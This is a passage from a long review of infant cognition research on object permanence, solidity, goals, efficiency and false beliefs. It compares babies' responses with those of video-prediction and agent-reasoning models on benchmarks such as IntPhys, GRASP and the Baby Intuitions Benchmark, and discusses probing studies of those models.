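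Premise 2 needed some care. One cycle of the impossible event took 12 seconds, against 8 for the possible one. To make the screen appear to pass through the box, the experimenters switched between two identical stages with a one-way mirror. This made the light flicker, so they included the flicker in the habituation trials too. In the control experiment, where the box stood beside the screen, the full swing took just as long and had the same flicker, but the babies had no overall preference for it, which is a good answer to most objections about low-level differences.

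Premise 3 is more controversial. Babies often prefer a familiar sight until they have fully taken it in, and then prefer new ones. The full swing was the familiar motion, so babies who were only partly used to it might have looked longer at it because it was familiar. In 1998 the psychologist Marshall Haith argued more generally that researchers should rule out perceptual explanations like this before crediting babies with concepts.

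Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested the familiarity explanation by varying what was familiar. They habituated 36 babies to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a partial swing up to a block, or a full swing apparently through a block. Every baby then saw all three events and a partial swing with no block. If babies look longer at an event because it is impossible, they should do so whichever event they were habituated to. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity explained the looking times.

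The original control experiment counts against this explanation, since the full swing was just as familiar there. However, control babies who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials, so familiarity or order may have had some effect. The evidence for this explanation also has limits. A sample of 36 babies in three groups is small for ruling out an effect of impossibility, and babies who have repeatedly watched a screen pass through a block may stop finding it odd.

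Evidence from other experiments favours the defenders. If the violation effect were a preference for partly familiar sights, full habituation would probably have changed it, but habituation made no clear difference in the pooled looking-time studies. Familiarity also can't easily explain the experiment with the self-moving box, where two groups of infants saw the same disappearance and only those who thought the box couldn't move by itself reacted.

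Paulus treats the violation-of-expectation method as a hypothesis that can itself fail, and argues that psychologists should stop using it. Margoni and colleagues review the criticisms and the replies to them, and warn against rejecting the method's results out of general scepticism. *ManyBabies 5*, a large project across many laboratories, plans to test how age, familiarity and complexity affect whether babies prefer old or new sights. Its results will help assess premise 3, but replicating the rotating-screen experiment on the same scale would help more.

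Premise 5 raises a different problem, because one experiment can't show exactly what the babies expect. They might know only that screens stop where something was standing. The case for a general concept rests on the variety of the results, since rods, ducks, balls and walls have little in common except that they are objects. Spelke once thought that infants reason about objects much as adults reason explicitly about mechanics. She now rejects this because adults have the same system and use it unconsciously. She favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the system works like the physics engine in a video game, which uses each object's position and motion to calculate where it will be a moment later, whether or not it is in view.

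### "Gavagai"

The object concept may also help children learn words. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". The linguist can't find out which by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. A child learning a first language faces a similar problem. As with "grue", the evidence fits too many meanings, so what the child learns depends on which meanings come naturally.

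Quine thought that young children don't start with "rabbit" either. On his view, a baby uses "mama" like "water", as a word for more of the same stuff turning up here and there, and the child learns to distinguish one thing from another only through grammar. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argues that even young infants already have one concept that distinguishes individual things, that of a physical object. The identical ducks behind two screens illustrate this, because a baby who saw only duck-stuff, now on the left and now on the right, would have no reason to expect two ducks.

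In 1991 Nancy Soja, Carey and Spelke tested whether this concept guides word learning. They showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object, gave it a made-up name and asked which of two other things had the same name. The children usually chose a whole object of the same shape in a different material over pieces of the original material. When the name was given to a heap of something soft, such as a gel, they usually chose the same material in a different shape. Their choices did not depend on whether they had mastered the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some water", which is evidence against Quine's account.

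The experiment doesn't show that younger babies would do the same. The object concept also solves only part of Quine's problem. It makes a child more likely to take "gavagai" to name the whole rabbit than a part of it, but the child still has to find out whether the word means "rabbit", "animal" or "pet".

### What a network would have to show

The infant experiments suggest what to ask of a network, including the video models that researchers have begun to test. To count as having this concept, a network should meet the following conditions:

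1. It groups surfaces that move together into one thing, even if their colours and shapes differ. It may use colour and shape as well, as adults do, but not only those.
2. It goes on representing a fully hidden object, including where it is, for at least a few seconds.
3. It expects objects to move on continuous paths, and infers two objects when one could not have made both appearances.
4. It expects a solid object to block another, including when one of them is hidden.
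5. It expects an inert object to start moving only when something touches it.
6. It does all this for unfamiliar objects that it can't classify, and in scenes unlike those it trained on.
7. Its prediction error rises at the violation, and doesn't rise in a matched scene with the same motion and no violation, such as one with the box beside the screen.
8. It uses the same internal representation of the object for different purposes, such as predicting, counting and choosing where to search, and changing that representation changes all of these in the way that a change in the object would.

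## Whether video models have the object concept

Most of the evidence on whether a network can meet the conditions for an infant-like object concept comes from models that learn to predict video. Researchers usually compute such a model's surprise score, which takes the place of looking time, as follows:

1. Cut each video into overlapping windows of 16 to 32 frames.
2. Give the model the first few frames of a window, called the context, and let it predict the rest.
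3. Measure how far the prediction is from what the video actually contains.
4. Average these errors over all windows, or take the largest one.
5. Subtract the possible video's error from the impossible video's, and count a positive result as correct.

The two videos have to match closely, because a busy background can raise the error for reasons unrelated to physics. The IntPhys benchmark and its successor therefore use sets of four videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path. The ball should hit a brick and change course if one lies in the way, and roll straight on if the path is clear. Showing both motions with and without the brick gives two possible videos and two impossible ones. A model whose error is always larger when the ball changes course would get one pair right and the other wrong, and score 50%, the same as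 guessing.

### Built-in objects and learned features

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, did well on tests of this kind, but its designers gave it scenes already divided into objects and a separate slot, or list of numbers, for each object. It learns from video how the contents of the slots change. PLATO is therefore evidence that a network can learn how objects behave, but not that a network would divide a scene into objects on its own. Xu and Cai still use Physical Concepts, the set of test videos that came with PLATO.

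Researchers still develop models with slots. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides the past of some objects during training, so that the network has to infer what they did from how the others behaved. This raised the network's average accuracy on questions about videos from 77% to 84%.

V-JEPA has no slots. It consists of an encoder, which turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers called features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of hidden patches. The error is

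*error = average over hidden patches of | predicted features − actual features |*

The encoder and the predictor learn together, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact flutter of leaves. A model that predicts pixels has to try to predict those details too.

Garrido and colleagues report that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. GRASP adds events such as falling and support, and InfLevel uses filmed scenes. A pixel-predicting model and two models that answer in text did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did at least as well on every property as people recruited online when both were tested on a private set of IntPhys videos.

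The averages hide large differences between properties. For GRASP, Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks:

| Property | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Colour constancy, solidity, collision | no significant gain | |

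On InfLevel, training helped with permanence (72.1% against 52.5%) but not significantly with gravity or solidity. The failure on solidity matters more than the one on colour, because solidity is part of Spelke's definition of an object, while young babies also miss colour changes behind a screen. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow precise interactions such as collisions.

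Even these scores are best cases, because Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the highest accuracy for each model and property. They did the same for the untrained networks, so the comparison is fair. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reran GRASP with one fixed procedure for all properties, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%. A version with further training on video reached 55.6%, and one that also learned from physical measurements over time reached 57.8%. Other details of the two tests may differ, so the choice of context may not explain the whole drop from 66%.

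### More realistic scenes

Bordes and colleagues made IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys. Its 1,416 videos show realistic scenes, often from a moving camera, and objects tend to stay hidden for longer than in the original. The videos test models on object permanence, continuity, solidity and the principle that objects keep their properties.

| | Main set (%) | Held-out set (%) |
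|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People (majority of three) | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Each model's main-set figure is the best of several runs with different settings. People also had the harder task, since they judged one video at a time while V-JEPA 2 compared matched pairs. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models can't retain information about hidden objects for long enough. The moving camera doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, because the predictive models were also close to chance when the camera stayed still.

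Newer text-producing models have not done much better. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether each IntPhys 2 video showed a possible event, and the models scored between 48% and 50%. One model called most events possible regardless of what the video showed. Adding descriptions of the scene and explanations of physically similar events raised the best score to 54%. Stronger commercial models may well do better.

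Scores are higher when researchers train a probe on labelled examples of possible and impossible videos. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) counted a scene as correct only if the probe ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones. Guessing would get one scene in six right. VideoMAE, a model trained to reconstruct pixels, scored highest at 73.9%. V-JEPA 2 reached 66.0%, though its results varied a lot between runs.

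These results required a probe that could compare different moments in a video. A linear probe on VideoMAE's activity, averaged over the whole clip, got only 31.4% of scenes right. As with any powerful probe, it's hard to tell how much of the answer the model had computed and how much the probe added. Ranking four matched videos is also easier in one respect than judging each separately, because anything unusual about a scene affects all four. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested probes on single videos, and every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

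Diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE in that comparison. *LikePhys* (2025) gives diffusion models a test closer to the infants'. It adds noise to a possible and an impossible video and checks which one the model restores more accurately. Larger models did better, but current models still had trouble with complex and chaotic motion.

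### What makes the error rise

A positive surprise score shows only that the impossible video was harder to predict, so Xu and Cai also measured the error at the violation. To locate it, they found the first frame in which the possible and impossible videos differed and marked the patches where the object's outline had changed between them. In one pair, the surprise score was 0.069 in those patches but −0.017 over the whole prediction, so averaging hid a correct response.

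The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs early in training, but this was partly temporary. They agreed on about 89% before training, 59% at the lowest point and 89% at the end. Agreement was as high in an untrained network as in a fully trained one, so it can't alone show that a network knows about objects. Counting only the error at the violation also affected models' accuracy differently. On continuity, it lowered the accuracy of a model trained on head-camera video from about 80% to 54%, but raised that of a larger V-JEPA from about 68% to 73%.

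In one IntPhys pair, three of four models had a larger error at the crucial spot in the *possible* video. Xu and Cai suggest that this may be because the object was moving there only in the possible video. An experiment by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, makes this kind of explanation more plausible. They showed V-JEPA 2 a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling:

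| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

The model's average error was larger for stopping than for falling in both settings, so it was right over the opening and wrong over the platform. The simplest explanation is that it predicted more falling and that what lay below had little effect on its prediction. In the rotating-screen experiment, by contrast, babies' preference for the full swing depended on whether the box was in the way.

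Hristov and colleagues also looked for a single error threshold above which a video would count as impossible. With the threshold that worked best on separate scenes, the model was right 80.7% of the time over openings but only 27.1% over platforms. It wrongly flagged as impossible every video in which a sphere came to rest on a solid platform. The test was demanding because the model had to predict the next 36 frames from only 12, and it might do better over shorter intervals.

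Changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. In videos of colliding and interacting objects, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error of a smaller version of V-JEPA 2. Repeating a single frame usually raised it, although a ball frozen in mid-air arguably violates physics too. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, showed V-JEPA 2 films of an object escaping from a closed hand. The model's error followed the amount of movement in the picture and never the moment that people rated as surprising.

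The model's internal activity contains some information about what is physically possible. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues' linear probes distinguished possible from impossible videos 57.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Similar probes identified which of four colour and lighting versions a video came from 97.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This suggests that information about colour and lighting is easier to read from the model, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so the figures don't measure how much of each kind of information it has. On unaltered videos alone, the physics probe was right 54.8% of the time, barely better than a probe using simple pixel statistics.

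### What remains of a hidden object

A better test of permanence is to check whether the hidden object is still in the model's prediction while it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar call their method a belief probe, though it doesn't assume that the model has beliefs. It works like this:

1. Render a ball moving across a scene, and make two versions of what follows. In one the ball carries on, and in the other it vanishes.
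2. From that moment, remove the strip containing the ball's path from the model's input, so the ball is hidden.
3. Let V-JEPA 2's predictor fill in the features of the missing strip.
4. Run both complete versions through the encoder, and check which one the prediction is closer to at each moment.

In 92% of scenes, the model's prediction just after the ball disappeared was closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to 0%. For scenes that had never contained a ball, the figures were 30% and 0%. Predictions from a larger and a smaller version of the model also stopped reflecting the ball within 0.3 seconds.

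A still ball lasted longer in the models' predictions. From half a second onwards, the best of the three models favoured the ball's presence in 41% of scenes on average. That is well above the 7% or less for scenes without a ball, but a program that copied the last visible image would score about 97%. The still ball is the closer comparison with the rotating-screen experiment, in which babies had to remember a stationary box for around three seconds.

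The model still kept a weak trace of the moving ball. Its prediction was always slightly closer to the version with the ball than it would have been if the ball had never appeared, but not close enough to change the result.

Xie and Alanwar also showed the model a box closing over a ball. For the next 3.5 seconds, a linear probe could detect from the encoder's activity whether the closed box contained a ball, with 91–100% accuracy. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in 2% of scenes after about half a second and in none after that. So the model's encoder retained the information that the box contained a ball, but its predictor hardly used it.

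The way the model trains may be part of the problem. V-JEPA's training usually hides the same area in every frame, and the predictor can often fill it in from the surrounding area in the same frame, without using earlier ones. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the original training, one of the three models kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it.

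Models that predict something other than features also had trouble keeping track of hidden objects. VideoMAE retained almost no information about a hidden ball. Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a compressed video, retained information about a stationary hidden ball for over two seconds but lost track of one that a moving box carried away.

### Training for permanence

Xie and Alanwar changed what the model retained about hidden objects by changing its training. They first trained the predictor on natural videos in which part of the picture disappeared partway through and stayed hidden. Its predictions then retained a still ball until the end of the test and a moving one for 1.1 seconds. But between about 1 and 2.5 seconds, the prediction for the moving ball mostly matched a ball that had stopped where it was last visible. The model had learned to treat hidden objects as stationary,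 a reasonable assumption for objects like cups on a table but a poor one for moving balls.

They then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball would be there when the box opened rose from 5% to 100%. In the two control conditions, the share stayed at 0%, so the model had not just learned to predict a ball in every box.

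This training also raised V-JEPA 2's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on similar scenes without boxes raised the score too, so the gain is not clear evidence that IntPhys measures permanence. Which type of training helped most depended on how Xie and Alanwar calculated the score. Before this training, the model scored 84.2% even though it lost track of a moving ball within 0.3 seconds, so a high IntPhys score is weak evidence that a model keeps track of what it can't see.

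In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on a much larger scale. They wrote 150 programs, each producing one type of scene, and modelled many of the scenes on infant experiments. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places before opening again. In others, an object approaches a gap that is either large enough for it or too small. Each program made 10,000 training videos with varied objects, lighting and timing.

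Each model had to continue a video from just before the important event. Twenty people compared the results from 14 models without knowing which model had made each one. The trained model came first among the four that directly continue a video and third overall. Based on its rating, people would prefer the two leading commercial systems to it in only about 56% of comparisons, even though its videos had a much lower resolution.

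The 300 test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training videos, so a good result shows that the model can handle new versions of familiar events. Training on those events also gives it an advantage over competitors that were not trained on them. The babies in the drawbridge experiments needed no such training. The ratings are also relative, so a model could rank first and still make objects vanish fairly often.

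### Finding physical information inside a model

Another approach is to find where a model represents physical information and then change that representation. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers, rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and fell again towards the output. An object's direction of motion also became readable about a third of the way through, while its speed was readable from the start.

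Some of the network's components at this depth, called attention heads, combine information from nearby places and moments. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed this local processing, the network did much worse on physics and other tasks involving time, but classified photographs about as well as before. This is causal evidence that the network uses these heads to process events over time. The evidence is less specific to objects, because tasks such as detecting shuffled videos also depend on these heads.

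Joseph and colleagues argue that the model doesn't work like a physics engine, which would store each object's position and motion once and use them for every task. They found no patches reserved for particular objects. The model spread information about direction over dozens of dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the information about whether a video was possible.

The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than the other two findings. "Moving left" and "something impossible happened" are different pieces of information, so even a physics engine might store them separately. If the network used different information about the same ball to predict its path and to detect its disappearance, that would count against a shared representation.

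Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, went further and tried to control a small VideoMAE's judgements. A probe at one layer gave a direction *w* for "impossible". Adding enough of this direction to the activity made the probe classify every video as impossible, and subtracting it made every video possible. But the same probe provided the direction and measured the effect. If *h* is the activity, *b* the probe's constant and *α* the amount added, then

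*new probe score = w · (h + α × w / |w|) + b = old probe score + α × |w|*

The score has to rise, whatever the network does with the information. When Alam made the change in later layers, it had no effect, but this is also unavoidable, since later layers can't influence an earlier one. Only a matching change in the network's own predictions would show that it uses this direction.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, did measure the effect on predictions, but in small networks that receive objects' positions and speeds rather than pictures. A readout for object permanence became stronger when an object was hidden, and removing the corresponding direction from the networks' activity affected their predictions during long occlusions. But comparisons with random and mismatched directions gave mixed results, so it isn't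 clear how much of the effect was specific to permanence.

### How the models compare with infants

Current video models probably don't have the infants' object concept, although they have learned some of what it requires. They respond to vanishing objects in simple scenes, and at least one carries information about a ball inside a closed box. Their main weakness is in using this information. V-JEPA 2's error did not change in the right way when a platform replaced an opening, and its predictor lost track of a moving ball almost immediately.

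These failures could come from a network's predictor rather than a lack of knowledge, much as poor reaching can hide what a baby knows. V-JEPA 2 fits this reading, since its encoder already carried the information and a few thousand training steps were enough to make it predict a ball in a box. But the training could also have taught it a narrow rule about boxes. Testing the same model with screens, tunnels and closed hands, without further training, would help to distinguish these explanations.

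Comparing the models with adults on IntPhys 2 may also make them look less like infants than they are. Infants succeed in simple, carefully staged scenes, often after watching similar events several times, and might do badly with moving cameras and cluttered rooms. They differ from the models in the range of simple experiments in which they succeed and in the controls used in those experiments.

These studies leave out several of the most informative infant experiments. None tests whether a model connects the two ends of the half-hidden rod, or whether it infers from the paths of the identical ducks that there are two of them. A model could predict that a red patch will come back from behind a screen without representing it as a particular object, and the duck test could reveal this.

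## The concept of an agent

An object in Spelke's sense moves only when something touches it. Hands, dogs and people move without being touched, and babies don't seem to find that odd. They seem to have another concept for things that move by themselves and pursue goals efficiently. Psychologists call such things agents. An agent needn't look like a person, and in many experiments it is a box or a coloured shape.

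The concept has several layers, and a baby or a network could have some without the others:

- *Animacy*: the thing can start moving by itself.
- *Goals*: its movements aim at something, so it will change its path to get there.
- *Efficiency*: it takes the cheapest route to its goal that the surroundings allow.
- *Beliefs*: it acts on how it takes the world to be, which may be wrong.

A wind-up toy moves by itself but doesn't aim at anything. A homing missile aims at something and takes an efficient path, but few people would explain its path by what it believes. The six-month-olds who reacted differently to a vanished box depending on whether it could move by itself showed some grasp of animacy, but that experiment didn't test the other layers. (Whether babies also prefer agents who help others is a separate matter.)

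### Goals and efficiency

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether babies see a reach as aimed at an object. Babies of six and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys, a ball and a bear. Once they had lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys. The hand then either reached to the same place as before, which now held the other toy, or took a new path to the original toy. The babies looked longer when the hand went for the other toy, although it was making the familiar movement. When a rod replaced the hand, they showed no such preference.

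A simple association between the hand and the toy could also produce this result, but then the babies should have associated the rod with the toy too. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning*, describe a 2005 experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Luo and Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself and then used the box in Woodward's test. The babies treated it as having a goal. A box looks no more like a hand than a rod does, so self-movement seems to matter more than appearance.

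In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether infants expect an agent to move efficiently toward its goal. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The experimenters then took the barrier away. In one test event, the small circle went straight to the large one, which was a new movement. In the other, it jumped as before, though nothing was in its way. The babies looked longer at the needless jump. A control group had seen the same jumps with no barrier from the start, and these babies didn't look longer at the jump in the test. So the babies in the first group apparently related the movement to both the goal and the obstacle.

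If agents don't waste effort, the effort they accept shows how much they want something. In 2017 Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Spelke tested whether ten-month-olds make this inference. A cartoon character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused a medium one. For the other target it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the character jumps only when the target is worth the effort, then

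*value of second target > cost of medium barrier > value of first target*

The babies then saw the character choose between the two targets with no barriers. They looked longer when it chose the first target. The result was similar when the barriers were replaced with slopes of different steepness or gaps of different widths. For each target, the character had crossed one barrier and refused another, so the babies couldn't have learned its preference by counting how often it approached each target.

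### Beliefs

Beliefs are harder to test because a true belief usually predicts the same behaviour as the facts. If Anna thinks her ball is in the basket, and it is, an observer can predict where she will look just from where the ball is. Psychologists therefore use false beliefs. In the classic task, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, then sees it moved to another place. The experimenter asks where the person will look for it. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four.

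In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that much younger children succeed if they don't have to answer a question. Fifteen-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes while she could see it and sometimes not. If she had missed the move, the babies looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy, but if she had seen the move, they looked longer when she reached into the empty one.

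Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds look in advance at where a person with a false belief is about to reach. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed twice to replicate the result, first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place that matched the actor's false belief, which doesn't differ significantly from chance.

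Two of the original researchers then joined a larger attempt. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original videos. Only about half looked at the right place, even when they could predict the action without considering anyone's beliefs. The videos didn't reliably get toddlers to predict anything, so we can learn little from this failure about whether toddlers understand false beliefs. But it removes one of the main pieces of evidence that they do.

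The wider ManyBabies consortium's ten-year review of infant research, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, reports that some findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of current methods. Among the positive results, *Longer looking to agent with false belief* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) found that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, looked longer at a character with a false belief about a ball's location than at one with a true belief.

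The failed replications all measured where children looked in advance, while Onishi and Baillargeon measured how long babies looked afterwards. Their result could therefore still hold, but babies might know only that people look for an object where they last saw it, a simpler explanation that doesn't require them to represent what the woman thinks.

Adults also use beliefs to explain actions. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) asked 41 adults to rank statements about the beliefs of a character who was searching boxes for keys. The rankings correlated strongly with how much each belief explained the character's actions (0.81), and much less with how likely the belief was to be an accurate description (0.36).

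The evidence that infants represent goals and efficiency is much stronger than the evidence that they represent false beliefs. But an early grasp of goals could help children understand beliefs later, even if infants don't attribute beliefs at all. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* reports that one-year-olds who stayed interested in displays of intentional action for longer did better on false-belief tasks at four. The correlation was 0.38, and differences in vocabulary and self-control didn't explain it.

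### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Most of these experiments used different displays, so it's hard to compare their results or to give the same tests to a network. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, used six tasks that look alike. An agent, a simple shape without eyes or limbs, moves around a grid seen from above. The observer watches eight videos in which the agent behaves consistently, and then two outcomes, one expected and one unexpected.

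The researchers tested 58 eleven-month-olds in a total of 288 Zoom sessions. They also tested three neural networks, two that predicted the agent's next movement and one that predicted the whole next frame of the video. The networks had first trained on thousands of simpler videos from the same grid world, all with expected outcomes. The researchers used each network's largest prediction error during an outcome in place of looking time.

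In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if babies had no real preference.

| Task | Unexpected outcome | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Two objects swap places and the agent goes to the one it used to ignore | Looked longer (*p* = 0.049) | Two showed no difference; one had a larger error for the *expected* outcome |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, not a new one, goes to the ignored object | No clear difference (*p* = 0.07, in the wrong direction) | No difference |
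| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the ignored object although it could reach its usual one | No difference (*p* = 0.89) | Only the video network responded |
| Efficient agent | The agent repeats a detour after the obstacle has gone | Looked longer (*p* = 0.008) | All three responded, more strongly than infants |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that has always made needless detours makes another | No clear difference (*p* = 0.12) | No larger error |
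| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No difference (*p* = 0.85) | Responded only if the barrier that the key removes was absent |

The networks most clearly failed to learn that agents pursue objects rather than places. The network that failed in the goal-directed task had a larger error when the agent followed its usual object to a new place, so it had apparently learned a regularity about paths. The *p*-value for the babies is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they had also passed this task in a smaller first experiment, and the result agrees with Woodward's.

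Stojnić and colleagues add that infants expect efficiency even from agents with an inefficient past, while the networks don't. The evidence for this is weaker, because infants showed no clear preference in the inefficient-agent task. The researchers rely on this result not differing significantly from the result for efficient agents, but the study may have had too few infants to detect a difference.

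The babies showed the predicted reaction in only two of the six tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this may be because a new agent is interesting in itself, a changed layout may look like a different place, and the babies had no experience of what the key does. Because the babies reacted so little overall, a hypothetical observer that was never surprised matched them better than any network did (an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.30 to 0.49). The benchmark therefore partly tests what its designers think babies know, and a network with a perfect score would not closely resemble these babies.

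### Later networks

Researchers have since tested other models on the full benchmark. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's surprise was higher for the unexpected outcome. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Original three networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 26–48 | 81 | 49 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48–50 | 49 | 75 | 99 |
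| Inaccessible goal | 74–82 | 86 | 86 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency (average) | 83–89 | 77 | 95 | 96 |
| Inefficient agent only | 50–74 | 34 | 86 | 97 |
| Instrumental action | 67–80 | 85 | 72 | 98.5 |

The video transformer, a network that compares every part of its input with every other part, comes from *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023). It did well on the goal-directed task, but Hein and Diepold found that it relied on quirks of its training videos, in which the key had always been right next to the agent. In 47% of cases in the instrumental task, the network at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, even though the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear before anyone had used the key.

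*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces IRENE. Its input lists the things in each frame, with their type, colour, shape and position, so it doesn't have to find the agent in the picture. The researchers conclude from its multi-agent score that it can link preferences to particular agents. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with its score on the goal-directed task, where it did no better than chance at identifying what a single agent prefers.

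### Inverse planning

The Bayesian planner scores highest because its designers built the concept of an agent into it. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) use inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal by working out which goal would make its actions a sensible plan.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a ball three steps to its right and a cup three steps to its left. The probability that it takes action *a*, given its goal, is

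*P(a | goal) = exp(−β × cost of a) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible action)*

The cost of an action is the total number of steps to the goal if the agent starts with that action. The number *β* measures the agent's efficiency. An agent with a *β* of 0 moves at random, and one with a high *β* nearly always takes the shortest route.

If the agent wants the ball, stepping right leads to a total of 3 steps and stepping left to a total of 5, because the agent has to come back. With a *β* of 1, it steps right with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88. An agent that wanted the cup would step right with probability 0.12. An observer who has no idea which object the agent wants, and then sees it step right, can use Bayes' rule:

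*P(ball | right) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88*

A second step to the right raises this to 0.98.

The observer can also learn what the agent prefers. Suppose the agent has gone to the ball in all eight earlier videos. A simple rule estimates the probability that it wants the ball again as (times chosen + 1) / (videos + 2), which is 0.90 here. Now the objects swap places, as in the goal-directed task. If the agent takes two steps left, towards the ball, the probability rises by 0.10 to nearly 1, but if it takes two steps right, towards the cup, the probability falls by 0.76 to 0.14. The model uses the size of this change as one of its measures of surprise.

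The observer can use the same calculation to judge whether an agent moves efficiently. A step away from the only goal has a probability of 0.12 if *β* is 1 and 0.5 if *β* is 0. Each such step therefore makes the odds that the agent moves at random, rather than with a *β* of 1, about four times higher. After enough of these steps, detours no longer surprise the observer.

Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with this model because, they say, the model makes strong assumptions and its designers tuned its measure of surprise on artificial data similar to the test. The model also receives the positions of the agent and objects directly, and its goals are always objects, never places, because its designers wrote it that way. Its score shows that these assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but not that a network could learn them from video or that babies do this calculation.

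Adults' judgements provide better evidence that people do something similar. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed people animations of two shapes that help, ignore, compete with or hinder each other. Their model, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator, correlated 0.82 with people's judgements of the shapes' goals. Each alternative, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a network trained on such animations, correlated below 0.6. When two shapes pulled an object in opposite directions, the trained network often misclassified this as cooperation. The planning model also made mistakes about competition, identifying the goals correctly 59% of the time compared with 76% for people.

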